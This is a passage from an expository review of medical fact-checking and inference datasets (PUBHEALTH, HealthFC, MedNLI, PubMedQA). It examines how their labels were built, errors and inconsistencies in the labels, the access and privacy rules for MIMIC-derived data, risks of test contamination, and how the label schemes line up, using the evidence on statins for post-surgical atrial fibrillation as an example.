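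Dai and colleagues used the same scores to build another dataset, FakeHealth, in which any item with fewer than three stars counts as "fake". Their labels have some of the same problems, but they apply to the whole articles that the reviewers graded, whereas PUBHEALTH applies the grade to the headline alone. FakeHealth also records the result for each criterion, which researchers could use to find out how many of PUBHEALTH's "false" headlines came from stories that handled the evidence well.

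#### The cooling cap

Kotonya and Toni's printed examples include the claim "FDA allows marketing of cooling cap to reduce hair loss during chemotherapy", dated 15 December 2015 and labelled "mixture". The claim is true. According to *FDA Allows Marketing of Cooling Cap to Reduce Alopecia During Chemotherapy*, a notice from the European Society for Medical Oncology, the FDA, the American drug regulator, cleared the cap on 8 December 2015 for women with breast cancer.

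Kotonya and Toni don't name the website behind this item, but it was very probably HealthNewsReview. It can't have been AP or Reuters, whose headlines are all labeled "true" in the dataset, and a fact-checking website would have had little reason to check an official announcement that nobody disputed. HealthNewsReview also graded about 600 news releases, on slightly different criteria, and the claim reads like the title of one. It has exactly the same wording as the title of an article in *The ASCO Post*, a newspaper for cancer specialists, *FDA Allows Marketing of Cooling Cap to Reduce Hair Loss During Chemotherapy*. If this is right, "mixture" means the reviewers gave the announcement three stars.

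AP covered the same decision under the headline "FDA clears cold cap to save hair during breast cancer chemo". Under Kotonya and Toni's rule for news agencies, that headline would count as "true". The dataset's rules can therefore label the same fact differently depending on who reported it.

If the test set has the same mix of sources as the whole dataset, about 240 of its 1,183 claims carry HealthNewsReview grades. A model given the accompanying review may be able to infer the grade from the reviewers' complaints, but one that answers from memory, and has learned that the FDA cleared the cap, will answer "true" and be marked wrong.

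### Errors in the paper and differences between copies

The paper's table of labels lists 1,526 "mixture" claims and 299 "unproven" ones, but its figures for the individual websites add up to 1,738 and 348. The larger numbers must be right, because they bring the total to 11,832 claims, while the table's counts fall 261 short.

The paper also describes most claims in the dataset as false, but 52% are labelled "true" and 30% "false". Anyone who relied on this description to set a majority baseline would predict "false" instead of "true". The description does fit the five fact-checking websites, where 51% of the claims are "false", so it may be left over from an earlier stage of the work.

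The downloadable dataset differs from the one in the paper. For the release, Kotonya and Toni added 447 claims to help with fact-checking during the pandemic and removed some that were irrelevant, badly worded or nearly identical to others. The paper lists 9,466 claims for training, 1,183 for validation and 1,183 for testing, while the Hugging Face version has 9,832, 1,225 and 1,235.

That version also contains the unlabelled rows, and a researcher who forgets to drop them will count every answer on them as wrong. For both reasons, recent scores on the downloaded test set are not strictly comparable with those in the 2020 paper.

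### The first models

The articles in PUBHEALTH were too long for the models of 2020 to process easily, so Kotonya and Toni split the task in two. A model called Sentence-BERT compared each sentence of an article with the claim and picked the five most similar in meaning. A second model then predicted a label from the claim and those five sentences. Kotonya and Toni tried four versions of this second model, all related to the language model BERT, and trained each on PUBHEALTH.

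| Model | What it read besides the claim | Accuracy | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | Random sentences | 21.0% | 39.2% |
| BERT | The whole article | 55.4% | 56.5% |
| BERT | Five selected sentences | 66.0% | 63.9% |
| BioBERT 1.0 | Five selected sentences | 65.2% | 64.6% |
| BioBERT 1.1 | Five selected sentences | 68.9% | 67.5% |
| SciBERT | Five selected sentences | 69.7% | 70.5% |

The best model, SciBERT, was trained on 1.14 million scientific papers. Its accuracy was almost 18 percentage points above the majority baseline, but it got about 358 of the 1,183 test claims wrong. Kotonya and Toni didn't give people the same test, so there is no human score for comparison.

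Selecting relevant sentences improved results more than the choice of model did. BERT gained 10.6 points when it read five selected sentences instead of the whole article. With the whole article, it was only about 3 points better than always answering "true". The 21% result with random sentences is odd because it is worse than guessing. The model's average recall over the four labels in that test was 39%, so it must have predicted the rare labels far too often and missed most of the "true" claims.

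The results only partly support Kotonya and Toni's conclusion that fact-checking in a specialist subject benefits from models trained on specialist text. Among the specialist models, SciBERT beat ordinary BERT by 3.7 points, or 44 claims, but BioBERT 1.0 was slightly less accurate than BERT. The ten-claim gap between SciBERT and BioBERT 1.1 could easily be chance.

### Explaining the verdict

PUBHEALTH was also meant to test whether a model can explain a verdict in terms a layperson would understand. Each claim comes with a reference explanation, which researchers call the gold explanation. For the claim "Expired boxes of cake and pancake mix are dangerously toxic", labelled "mixture", Snopes explained that mouldy mix can cause life-threatening allergic reactions, but that expired mix is not in itself dangerous to ordinarily healthy people.

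Many of the gold explanations are less useful than this. For AP and Reuters stories, Kotonya and Toni used the first paragraph, which usually repeats the headline in more detail. For example, the claim that families told lawmakers about heparin deaths is labelled "true", and its explanation is a sentence about a man who urged lawmakers to protect patients. More than a third of the dataset has explanations of this kind. For HealthNewsReview, the explanation is the reviewers' summary of how reliable the story was.

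Kotonya and Toni treated explaining a verdict as a form of summarising. They trained one model on PUBHEALTH and another on the same number of non-health items from the same websites. They then compared the models' explanations with the gold ones using ROUGE, which measures how many words and phrases two texts share. On single words, the health-trained model scored 32.3 and the other 31.4. Copying the first three sentences of the article scored 29.0, so neither model had learned much.

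Shared words are a crude measure of a good explanation, so Kotonya and Toni also defined three kinds of coherence. If *C* is the claim, *E* is the explanation and *e*₁ to *e*ₙ are its sentences, then *E* has:

- **strong global coherence** if every sentence entails the claim: *e*ᵢ ⊨ *C* for all *i*
- **weak global coherence** if no sentence contradicts the claim: *e*ᵢ ⊭ ¬*C* for all *i*
- **local coherence** if no sentence contradicts another: *e*ᵢ ⊭ ¬*e*ⱼ for all *i* and *j*

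These definitions are precise but don't fit fact-checking well. A good explanation of why a claim is false should contradict the claim, and would then fail both global tests. Kotonya and Toni therefore counted such contradictions as neutral when the label was "false", but not when it was "mixture". The explanation about pancake mix has one sentence that contradicts the claim, so it would fail even the weak test, although it tells readers what they need to know. A single sentence of background is also enough to break strong coherence.

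Five people judged the explanations for 25 randomly chosen test claims. Kotonya and Toni also used three NLI models to evaluate the explanations for the whole test set. The figures below are the percentages of explanations that passed.

| | Strong global | Weak global | Local |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gold explanations, judged by people | 76.8 | 98.4 | 65.6 |
| Gold explanations, judged by NLI models | 1.3–8.7 | 75.9–87.6 | 52.1–55.2 |
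| Health-trained model, judged by people | 60.4 | 76.8 | 59.3 |
| Health-trained model, judged by NLI models | 0.6–7.6 | 76.2–89.7 | 60.1–64.6 |
| Other model, judged by people | 53.6 | 88.8 | 58.1 |
| Other model, judged by NLI models | 0.5–8.3 | 76.4–89.5 | 48.0–51.3 |

Kotonya and Toni conclude that NLI models can replace people in judging weak global coherence and local coherence, but say a larger study is needed to confirm this. The results in the table give reasons to doubt it. People found the gold explanations more locally coherent than the health-trained model's, while all three NLI models gave the opposite ranking. On weak global coherence, people scored the health-trained model 12 points below the other model, but the NLI models scored the two almost the same. The gap in human scores also counts against the paper's claim that training on health data improves the quality of explanations.

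The five people who judged the explanations often disagreed. Kotonya and Toni measured their agreement with a version of kappa that assumes a guesser would choose every option equally often. For the gold explanations, which journalists wrote, kappa was 0.24 on questions with two options, 0.48 with three and 0.39 with four. The four-option question in their sample questionnaire asks which of the labels "true", "false", "mixture" and "unproven" fits the claim, given the whole explanation. Agreement on four-option questions was 54.4%, so two people who had read the same explanation would choose different labels nearly half the time. This suggests that even a good reader often can't recover the label from the explanation, though the sample is tiny and the disagreement doesn't show that the labels are wrong.

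### Why use journalists' verdicts?

Kotonya and Toni wanted claims that people had seen in the news or online, with explanations written for readers without medical training. Fact-checking websites offer both in large numbers. Fact-checkers also back their verdicts with evidence. For the pancake claim, Snopes cited a case report from a journal of forensic medicine.

Relying on fact-checkers' verdicts is a weakness because PUBHEALTH, according to its dataset card on Hugging Face, is meant for studying claims that require expertise from outside journalism. The card describes the labels as "expert-generated", but the sections on who the annotators were and how they worked are blank. Fact-checkers are experts in checking claims, and some of HealthNewsReview's reviewers were doctors or researchers. For most of the labels, though, there is no record that anyone with medical training approved the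 verdict.

Vladika and colleagues' HealthFC dataset takes its verdicts from medical experts instead. Its 750 claims come from Medizin Transparent, a website run by the Austrian branch of Cochrane, an international organisation that reviews medical research. The website's team usually starts with a reader's question and searches research databases for relevant studies. They prefer systematic reviews, which combine the results of many studies, and use individual studies where no review exists. At least two team members check the quality of the studies, and a medical professional checks the finished article. For example, the verdict is "refuted" on whether regular vitamin C prevents colds and "supported" on whether melatonin helps with jet lag.

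HealthFC also records how strong the evidence is, which neither PUBHEALTH nor PubMedQA does. Each "supported" or "refuted" claim has a rating of low, medium or high, based on a framework that doctors use for clinical recommendations. Low ratings are the most common.

The experts were much less willing to reach a verdict than the journalists. They found 202 of the 750 claims supported and 125 refuted, and decided there was not enough information on the other 423, or 56%. In PUBHEALTH, only 3% of claims are "unproven", or 6.5% if we count only those from fact-checking websites. Part of the difference must come from the choice of claims, because fact-checkers look for rumours they can settle, while Medizin Transparent answers whatever its readers ask about diets and supplements. But Cochrane's standards are also stricter. Training on PUBHEALTH would therefore give a model very few examples of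 a careful refusal to decide.

HealthFC was hard for the models of its time. The best system that had to find the relevant sentences in the article reached a macro-F1 of 67.5%. A model given the sentences that Vladika and colleagues had marked by hand reached 81.9%, and a model given only the claims scored 39.3%. Vladika and colleagues take the claim-only score as a sign that the wording doesn't reveal the answers and that the model was drawing on knowledge already stored in it. But that score is well above the 24% that always answering "not enough information" would get, so the wording may still contain some clues.

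Because HealthFC relies on expert verdicts, it is small, with about one-sixteenth as many claims as PUBHEALTH. That was too few for its makers to set aside a separate test set. They also had to translate the claims and articles from German by machine, and they corrected the errors they noticed. Medical verdicts also go out of date. Medizin Transparent revises its verdicts as new studies appear, but HealthFC's data stops at the end of 2022.

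Expert labels can be disputed too. In *Decide less, communicate more*, Joseph, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied how clinical experts check real health claims from social media against medical research. The experts had trouble connecting the claims to clinical trials, and many claims were too vague to check. Joseph and colleagues conclude that verdicts on such claims are inherently subjective.

Even HealthFC, whose claims began as precisely worded questions, has some vague ones. *Evaluating Factual Density in Multi-Source RAG* (2026), a test of systems that search for medical evidence, lists five HealthFC claims that the experts found to be supported. One is whether "the probability of dying from cardiovascular disease" decreases in people who have already had a heart attack. The other four concern exercise or diet, so the original article was presumably about something heart patients can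 do to lower their risk. The claim doesn't say what, so a reader without the article can't tell what the experts confirmed.

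## How was MedNLI built, and what counts as entailment in a patient's notes?

Doctors assigned the labels in both MedNLI and HealthFC, but MedNLI's labels don't depend on medical research. Following SNLI's method, a doctor wrote three statements for each premise, and each label shows whether the doctor meant the statement to be definitely true, possibly true or definitely false of the patient.

### Sentences from intensive care

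The premises come from MIMIC-III, a database of intensive-care records from one Boston hospital. *MIMIC-III, a freely accessible critical care database* (Johnson, Pollard and colleagues, 2016) reports that it covers 38,597 adults admitted between 2001 and 2012, as well as 7,870 newborns. The adults' median age was about 66, and 11.5% of their hospital stays ended in death. Software removed names and other identifying details from the notes. It also shifted each patient's dates to between 2100 and 2200, keeping the intervals between them.

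To protect privacy further, MedNLI uses only the notes of patients who had died, according to Shivade (2019) in *MedNLI*, the dataset's official page. These patients were therefore probably sicker than most people in intensive care, who are themselves much sicker than the general population. A high score on MedNLI is weak evidence of how well a model would read a family doctor's notes, or notes from a hospital that uses different abbreviations.

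The doctors working with Romanov and Shivade recommended the "Past Medical History" section as the most informative part of a note. A simple program found this section by its heading, a second program split it into sentences, and Romanov and Shivade drew sentences at random. Some of their printed examples seem out of place in a past medical history, such as one about a patient who needed more and more help with breathing "during hospitalization" and another about a newborn's first cry. These may refer to earlier hospital stays, or the first program may sometimes have run past the end of the section.

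Taking single sentences from the notes also removes their context. One premise reports that some blood tests were elevated "as noted above", but neither the doctor nor the model has the earlier text.

### What the doctors had to write

The instructions told the doctors to use only the sentence, their knowledge of medicine and common sense. For the sentence "Patient has type II diabetes", they gave these examples:

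- **Definitely true (entailment):** "Patient suffers from a chronic condition"
- **Might be true (neutral):** "Patient has hypertension"
- **Definitely false (contradiction):** "The patient's insulin levels are normal without any medications"

The third example is questionable because in early type 2 diabetes, the body often makes a normal or even high amount of insulin but responds to it poorly. A statement that the patient's blood sugar was normal without treatment would have been a better contradiction, though a few patients achieve that through diet and weight loss. It is hard to write a medical statement that is definitely false of a patient when you have only one sentence about them.

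Four clinicians worked through 4,683 premises in six weeks and produced three premise-hypothesis pairs for each, or 14,049 pairs in total. Romanov and Shivade put 11,232 pairs in the training set, 1,395 in the development set and 1,422 in the test set. They kept all three pairs from a premise in the same set, so none of the 474 premises in the test set appear in the training set. The premises average 20 words and the hypotheses about six.

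### How this differs from logical entailment

In logic, a premise entails a hypothesis only if the hypothesis is true in every possible situation where the premise is true. By that standard, having type 2 diabetes does not entail having a chronic condition, because the sentence doesn't state that diabetes is chronic. MedNLI's doctors could supply that fact themselves. If *P* is the premise, *H* the hypothesis and *K* what a doctor knows, the labels mean roughly this:

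- **entailment:** *P* and *K* together imply *H* (*P*, *K* ⊨ *H*)
- **contradiction:** *P* and *K* together imply that *H* is false (*P*, *K* ⊨ ¬*H*)
- **neutral:** they imply neither

Nobody wrote *K* down, and it may differ between doctors. Much medical knowledge consists of generalisations with exceptions, so "definitely true" often means "true unless the case is unusual". "Neutral" is narrower than in logic, since the doctors had to write something that might be true of the patient. "The patient owns a piano" would be neutral in logic, but a doctor following these instructions would be more likely to write about a related illness or symptom.

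Romanov and Shivade's printed examples need different kinds of knowledge.

**Liver tests.** The premise is that ALT, AST and lactate were elevated, the hypothesis is "patient has abnormal lfts", and the label is "entailment". The hypothesis follows almost by definition once a reader knows that "lfts" are liver function tests and that ALT and AST are enzymes measured in them; the lactate result is irrelevant.

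In one MedNLI example, the premise describes a patient with type 1 diabetes whose last HbA1c was 13.3%, and the hypothesis, "The patient maintains strict glucose control", is labeled "contradiction". HbA1c reflects average blood sugar over the previous two to three months, and 13.3% is far above 7%, roughly a common target for adults with diabetes. However, the premise also mentions six episodes of a dangerous complication "attributed to poor medication compliance", so a model could get the answer right without knowing what 13.3% means. Many PubMedQA abstracts similarly explain their numbers in words.

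In one example, the premise is that endoscopies (examinations with a camera) of the patient's upper digestive tract and colon were "ultimately negative". The hypothesis is "Patient has no pain", and the label is "neutral". "Negative" means the doctors found nothing wrong, but pain can have causes that a camera doesn't show, and people also have these examinations for other reasons, such as bleeding. A model that associates "negative" with "no" might wrongly label the pair "entailment".

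Other examples show how far the labels can depart from strict logic. One premise says that a woman could not speak but seemed to understand well, and the hypothesis "Patient had aphasia" is labeled "entailment". Aphasia, a language disorder usually caused by brain damage, is a reasonable guess. But breathing tubes, which are common in intensive care, also stop people from speaking, so a strict reader would choose "neutral".

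Time causes a similar difficulty. The premise about the patient who needed more and more help with breathing is paired with the hypothesis "The patient is on room air" (without extra oxygen), and the label is "contradiction". The premise is in the past tense and the hypothesis in the present, so both could be true if the patient had since recovered. The label is right only if both sentences describe the same moment. People reading a pair like this usually assume they do, but software that searches a real patient's record can't, because a patient's condition changes.

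### How often did the doctors agree?

Before building the full dataset, Romanov and Shivade ran a pilot with two radiologists, who received 100 premises each. They discarded 16 of the 200, including some that contained little except placeholders for removed dates and names. The other 184 produced 552 pairs. Each radiologist then labelled the pairs that the other had written.

Their kappa of 0.78 implies that they disagreed on roughly 80 of the 552 pairs. Most of the disagreements were between "definitely true" and "maybe true". One radiologist would consider what is generally true, while the other thought of exceptions, such as that the patient might be lying or pregnant. The instructions don't specify how unlikely an exception has to be before a doctor can ignore it.

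After discussing the results, the team decided that the instructions were clear enough for anyone with medical training. Two doctors still in specialist training joined the radiologists to write the final dataset. This time, nobody labelled anyone else's pairs, because Romanov and Shivade lacked the time and money. Each label in MedNLI therefore records only what the doctor who wrote the pair intended.

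If a second doctor disagreed with the labels as often as in the pilot, about 210 of the 1,422 test pairs would get a different label. This estimate is rough because the pilot involved two people from the same specialty and did not include the two later writers.

### The first models

Romanov and Shivade trained four models on MedNLI and averaged the results of six training runs.

| Model | How it works | Test accuracy |
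|---|---|---|
| Feature-based system | Uses 35 hand-made measures, such as word overlap, negation words and the closeness of medical concepts | 51.9% |
| Bag of words | Adds up numerical representations of the words in each sentence, ignoring their order | 70.2% |
| InferSent | Reads each sentence in order, turns it into a list of numbers and compares the two lists | 73.5% |
| ESIM | Compares every word in the premise with every word in the hypothesis | 73.1% |

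All four did much better than chance. But the feature-based system, which relied mostly on comparisons between the two sentences, did worse than the classifier that scored 61.9% without seeing the premise. Simple similarity predicts the label poorly on MedNLI. "Patient has abnormal lfts" follows from its premise but shares no important word with it, while a contradiction may repeat the premise's words and add "no". The bag-of-words model came within 3.3 points of InferSent, so using word order helped only a little.

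Training on everyday inference transferred poorly to MedNLI. When Romanov and Shivade trained InferSent on SNLI's photo captions and tested it directly on MedNLI, it scored only about 49%. Training first on general text and then on MedNLI worked better, but added at most 2.4 points to the bag-of-words model, 0.9 to InferSent and 0.3 to ESIM.

#### Does medical text help?

All these models represent words with embeddings, lists of numbers learned from a large body of text so that words used in similar ways get similar numbers. The scores above come from embeddings trained on ordinary web pages. Romanov and Shivade also tested other embeddings in their place, and the next table shows how many percentage points each model gained or lost.

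| Text used to train the embeddings | Bag of words | InferSent | ESIM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | −3.5 | −3.5 | −4.4 |
| PubMed abstracts | +0.5 | +0.6 | +0.2 |
| MIMIC-III notes | +1.1 | +2.3 | +1.2 |
| Wikipedia, then MIMIC-III notes | +0.1 | +3.1 | +1.7 |

The hospital notes helped more than the research abstracts, even though the collection of abstracts was almost three times as large. This is probably because research papers contain few of the abbreviations and fragments that doctors use in notes. The best combination raised InferSent's accuracy to about 76.6%, with about 44 more test pairs classified correctly.

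Romanov and Shivade trained the embeddings on 2,078,705 notes, the number in the whole database, so the training text almost certainly included the notes that supplied the test premises. This overlap probably had little effect, because embeddings of this kind store how words are used in general and can't memorise whole sentences. The notes also contain neither the hypotheses nor the labels.

Romanov and Shivade also tried to give the models medical knowledge from SNOMED CT, a large network of medical terms that links, for example, lung consolidation to pneumonia. Adjusting the embeddings to make linked terms more similar lowered accuracy by 1.7 to 2.7 points. Using the network to direct the model's attention to related words in the two sentences added at most 0.3 points, or about four test pairs. This is too small to show that the method works, though Romanov and Shivade present it as a gain.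 They found that few of the related concepts in MedNLI are directly linked in the network, so most inferences would need several steps.

### What the models got wrong

Romanov and Shivade give examples of the errors that most of their models made, but don't count how many errors were of each type.

| Type of error | Premise | Hypothesis | Label | Models' answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers | "WBC 12, Hct 41." | "WBC slightly elevated" | entailment | contradiction |
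| Abbreviations | "No CP or fevers." | "Patient has no angina" | entailment | neutral |
| Negation | "Head CT was negative for bleed." | "The patient has intracranial hemorrhage" | contradiction | neutral |
| Medical knowledge | A mother's pelvic joint separated and she was put in traction | "She has orthopedic injuries" | entailment | neutral |
| World knowledge | "No known sick contacts" | "No recent travel" | neutral | entailment |

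The first error shows why numbers were hard for these models. WBC is the white blood cell count, and the upper limit of normal is usually around 11 (thousand cells per microlitre), so 12 is slightly high. The premise gives neither the limit nor the unit. A 2018 model could learn that 12 is high only if similar values appeared often enough in its training data.

The models handled up to 75% of negations correctly, so negation was less of a problem than the table might suggest. The head scan mistake is still serious, because a doctor who relied on it might think bleeding in the brain remained possible after a scan had found none.

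Some of the other errors are debatable. "CP" means chest pain, and angina is chest pain caused by poor blood flow to the heart, so a patient without chest pain would normally have no angina. But some people feel angina only in the jaw or arm, so a very cautious doctor might also answer "neutral". The models more likely gave that answer because they failed to link "CP" with angina.

Most of the models' mistakes came from confusing entailment with neutral, and neutral was the hardest label for all of them. The radiologists in the pilot also had trouble telling the two apart. A model that confuses them may lack medical knowledge, or it may have a different threshold for entailment from the doctor who wrote the pair. MedNLI has only one label per pair, so we can't use it to tell which explanation is right.

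### Who can use MedNLI?

MedNLI is available through PhysioNet, a repository of medical research data run by a laboratory at MIT. According to Shivade's page, users must become credentialed, complete a course on research with human data and sign an agreement. The PhysioNet agreement forbids them to try to identify patients or to share access to the data "with anyone else", and allows them to use the data only for lawful scientific research. Anyone who openly publishes results must also make the code available to other researchers.

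Getting access can take time. In June 2026, PhysioNet's *2026 News* (2026) warned of significant delays in reviewing applications because of staffing changes.

The same restrictions apply to material made from the data. Under PhysioNet's *Guidelines for creating datasets and models from MIMIC* (2024), researchers should treat such datasets and models as sensitive and share them only on PhysioNet under the original agreement. Herlihy and Rudinger's *MedNLI Is Not Immune* (2021) divides MedNLI into easy and difficult pairs, but publishes only the pairs' identification numbers. *Structured Prompt Optimization Advances Globally and Locally Interpretable Learning from Complex Text* (2026) goes further and withholds its models trained on a later version of MIMIC, because they could memorise patients' notes and reproduce them.

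#### Sending the notes to a commercial model

Most commercial models run on a company's computers, so testing one on MedNLI means sending that company sentences from patients' records. The agreement doesn't mention language models, but PhysioNet interprets the ban on sharing access as covering them. PhysioNet's advice on what researchers may do has become stricter.

PhysioNet's *Responsible use of MIMIC data with online services like GPT* (2023) ruled out ChatGPT and OpenAI's own API, but suggested Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service (provided the researcher opted out of human review), Amazon Bedrock, Google's Gemini through its cloud platform, and Anthropic's Claude.

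The current notice, PhysioNet's *Use of MIMIC Data with Large Language Models and Online Services* (2025), endorses no service. It applies to MIMIC-III and datasets derived from it, which include MedNLI, and strongly recommends running models locally. Researchers who use an online service must make sure that the company:

- does not retain the data
- does not train models on it
- does not let its staff read it

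The notice warns that a promise of "zero data retention" may not be enough, since a service may still keep logs or temporary copies. It says researchers should not use a service unless they can fully verify how it handles data. The wording is somewhat contradictory, because the notice says sending the data through a company's interface is prohibited and then gives conditions for doing so. The most natural reading is that PhysioNet allows it only under those conditions and holds the researcher responsible. PhysioNet's news pages list no newer rule up to November 2026.

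Researchers still use commercial models under special arrangements. *MedAdapter* (2024) describes using Azure with human review switched off. *UIC-AIHealth4All at ArchEHR-QA 2026* (2026), an entry in a competition on answering questions from clinical notes, describes the same setup through a university account covered by a contract for handling health data. Switching off human review meets only one of the three conditions, so researchers also have to check the other two.

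MedNLI's access rules make it much easier to test a model that anyone can download than one available only from a company. They also make published scores harder to check, because a researcher can't post the test premises next to a model's answers, and a reader who doubts a result needs credentials to repeat the test. Reports should specify the version of the data, since PhysioNet hosts a separate release called *MedNLI for Shared Task at ACL BioNLP 2019*.

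#### Do the rules prevent contamination?

Restricted access should make MedNLI less likely to contaminate training data than PubMedQA or PUBHEALTH, which anyone can download. The MedNLI test set shouldn't be on the public web unless somebody has broken the access agreement. But Romanov and Shivade printed a few examples in their paper, and the official page shows one training pair with its label.

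The test pairs could also leak during testing. If a researcher sends them to a service that keeps users' text for training, a later model may have seen them. *Do We Still Need Clinical Language Models?* (2023) points out that OpenAI once stored all inputs as training data, which broke MIMIC's rules, but that from January 2023 researchers could avoid this by using OpenAI's models through Azure. PhysioNet's conditions on retention and training, which exist to protect patients, also protect the test from this kind of leak.

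They don't help with models that researchers deliberately train on hospital notes. *Publicly Available Clinical BERT Embeddings* (2019) introduced a widely used model trained on about two million MIMIC-III notes, including notes used in some of its own test tasks. It calls the resulting bias negligible because those notes are a tiny part of the training text. That argument is weak because what matters is how much of the test appeared in the training text. A model trained on every note in MIMIC-III has seen every MedNLI premise, but not the hypotheses or the labels, so it can't simply recall the answers.

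Training on MIMIC-III notes may expose a model to MedNLI's test premises, which makes it difficult to say why clinical training helps. In a 2023 comparison, a model trained on PubMed text and MIMIC-III notes scored 90.0% on MedNLI, while a general model of the same size and design scored 85.2%. The difference probably comes mostly from exposure to medical language, but some of it could come from the test premises appearing in the training data. Researchers could test this by retraining the model without the notes of the patients in the test set.

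## Do the label formats mean the same thing, and how often are the labels wrong?

The labels at the two ends of each format are fairly easy to match. "Yes" in PubMedQA, "true" in PUBHEALTH and "entailment" in MedNLI all mark a claim as accepted, as does "support", which many other fact-checking datasets use. "No", "false", "contradiction" and "contradict" all mark it as rejected. The labels in between don't match, and even those at the ends differ in meaning when a claim rests on a single study.

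### What the middle labels mean

| Label | Where it appears | When it applies |
|---|---|---|
| maybe | PubMedQA | The results support the claim under some conditions, or support only part of it |
| mixture | PUBHEALTH | The claim is partly true or misleading |
| unproven | PUBHEALTH | Fact-checkers found no proof |
| neutral | MedNLI | The premise leaves the hypothesis open |
| not enough information | Many claim-verification datasets | The text doesn't address the claim, or contains too little to judge it |

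"Maybe" and "mixture" usually mean that the evidence points both ways, while the other three labels mean that evidence is missing. Suppose the invented ginger tea trial found that the tea relieved nausea but did not shorten migraine attacks, and the claim is that it does both. PubMedQA's annotators would answer "maybe" and a fact-checker would choose "mixture". In NLI the label would be "contradiction", because the whole claim is false if either part is false.

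Now suppose the tea did shorten attacks but the trial never measured nausea. "Neutral" and "not enough information" both fit, and a fact-checker who found no other study might choose "unproven". PubMedQA can have few such items, because the same researchers wrote both the question in the title and the abstract that answers it.

One of MedNLI's "neutral" pairs has the premise that a chest X-ray showed mild congestive heart failure, and the hypothesis that the patient complains of a cough. Heart failure often causes a cough, so the hypothesis is quite likely to be true, but the pair is neutral because the X-ray result doesn't include symptoms. "Neutral" therefore differs from PUBHEALTH's "mixture", which means that a claim is partly true, and from "unproven", which means that fact-checkers looked for proof and didn't find it.

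"Mixture" also covers more than claims that are partly true and partly false. Kotonya and Toni used it for the verdicts "lacks context", "exaggerates" and "truth! but overturned!". A claim can be accurate word for word and still lack context, so a model that looks for a false part may not find one.

The line between "unproven" and "false" in PUBHEALTH depends partly on fact-checkers' habits. The claim that Blue Buffalo pet food contains unsafe levels of lead is labeled "unproven" because the fact-checkers found no credible information that tests had shown this. The claim that children who watch at least 30 minutes of the cartoon "Peppa Pig" a day are 56 percent more likely to develop autism is labeled "false" because the Harvard study behind the figure doesn't exist. The fact-checkers found no evidence for either claim. "False" is a sensible verdict on an invented statistic, but the explanation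 doesn't show that the cartoon has no effect on autism, so a model doing NLI with that explanation as its premise should arguably answer "neutral".

### One study, several labels

A label on a medical claim can indicate whether a given text supports the claim, whether a study shows it, or whether it is true. MedNLI labels indicate whether the text supports the claim, and the reader can use medical knowledge to decide. A good fact-check determines whether the claim is true. PubMedQA labels fall between whether the text supports the claim and whether the study shows it, because the annotators judged what the experiments had found but did not grade how well the researchers had designed them.

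In PubMedQA's statin item, the text supports the claim, since the abstract describes atrial fibrillation as "significantly lower" in patients on statins. But it is doubtful whether the study shows the claim to be true, because it was not randomised. When Sakamoto and colleagues adjusted for other differences between the patients, the p-value rose from 0.005 to 0.05, the usual threshold for significance.

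The next table takes the study through each format. Only the first label is real, and the others are what each format's rules suggest.

| Format | Statement or question | Likely label |
|---|---|---|
| PubMedQA | Do preoperative statins reduce atrial fibrillation after bypass surgery? | yes |
| Support / contradict / not enough information | Preoperative statins reduce atrial fibrillation after bypass surgery | support |
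| NLI, about the patients | Fewer of the patients on statins developed atrial fibrillation | entailment |
| NLI, about the drug | Statins reduce atrial fibrillation after bypass surgery | neutral, on a strict reading |
| PUBHEALTH, news agency headline | Statins may cut irregular heartbeat after bypass, study finds | true |
| PUBHEALTH, fact-check | Statins prevent irregular heartbeat after bypass | unproven or mixture |

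The two NLI rows use the same premise, but one hypothesis describes 203 people in one hospital and the other describes what a class of drugs does. PubMedQA's question is worded like the second hypothesis, but its label is closer to a judgment on the first. In PUBHEALTH, the news headline would be labeled "true" without anyone checking it, while the fact-checker's verdict would depend on all the other research available at the time.

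### Do statins prevent atrial fibrillation after heart surgery?

The claim once had support from trials and guidelines. *The Role of Statins in the Management of Patients* describes a randomised trial with 200 patients in which a week of atorvastatin before heart surgery cut atrial fibrillation by 61%. It also cites a meta-analysis (a study that pools the results of earlier ones) of 12 randomised trials, which found a 58% reduction. According to NIHR's *a statin drug during admission for heart surgery*, a summary from a British research funder, European and American guidelines recommended statins around the time of heart surgery to reduce atrial fibrillation, but relied on small trials with limitations.

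A much larger trial, STICS, then found no benefit. Its researchers randomly assigned 1,922 patients, most awaiting bypass surgery, to take rosuvastatin or a placebo for up to eight days before the operation and five days after. After surgery, 21.1% of the rosuvastatin group and 20.5% of the placebo group developed atrial fibrillation. The drug may also have done harm, since 24.7% of the patients who took it had acute kidney injury, compared with 19.3% of the placebo group.

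STICS does not settle the PubMedQA question. A commentator in *STICS*, a report from the cardiology news site TCTMD, pointed out that earlier studies had found more benefit the longer patients had been on statins, so the trial's short course might explain its result. This matters because Sakamoto and colleagues' patients were already on statins, possibly for years. Or STICS may have used the wrong statin, since atorvastatin had worked in the earlier trials and rosuvastatin had not. Casadei, one of the STICS investigators, told TCTMD that she doubted this, because some small studies had suggested a benefit from rosuvastatin too.

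Later reviews still disagree. *Perioperative statin administration with decreased risk of postoperative atrial fibrillation* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2017) pooled 18 randomised trials and found a clear benefit, but only in bypass patients, the group in PubMedQA's question. *Preoperative statin therapy for adults undergoing cardiac surgery* (2024), a Cochrane review, pooled eight trials and concluded that statins may make little or no difference. It left out trials without a registered protocol, which probably removed many of the small early ones. Observational research still favours statins. *Comparative Effects of Different Statin Regimens on Postoperative Outcomes* compared 592 bypass patients who took no statin with 358 who took atorvastatin or rosuvastatin, and found less atrial fibrillation with either drug.

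The last column below shows the label each abstract would get under PubMedQA's rule about significant differences if the question were whether statins reduce atrial fibrillation after heart surgery. The ratios compare patients on statins with the others, and a ratio below 1 favours statins.

| Evidence | Patients | Result (95% confidence interval) | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sakamoto and colleagues, observational | 203 | Odds ratio 0.327 (0.107–0.998) | yes |
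| STICS, randomised | 1,922 | Odds ratio 1.04 (0.84–1.30) | no |
| Li and colleagues, 18 trials | 3,995 | Risk ratio 0.69 (0.56–0.86) | yes |
| Cochrane review, 8 trials | 5,592 | Risk ratio 0.87 (0.72–1.05) | no |
| *Comparative Effects of Different Statin Regimens on Postoperative Outcomes*, observational | 950 | Lower incidence with either statin | yes |

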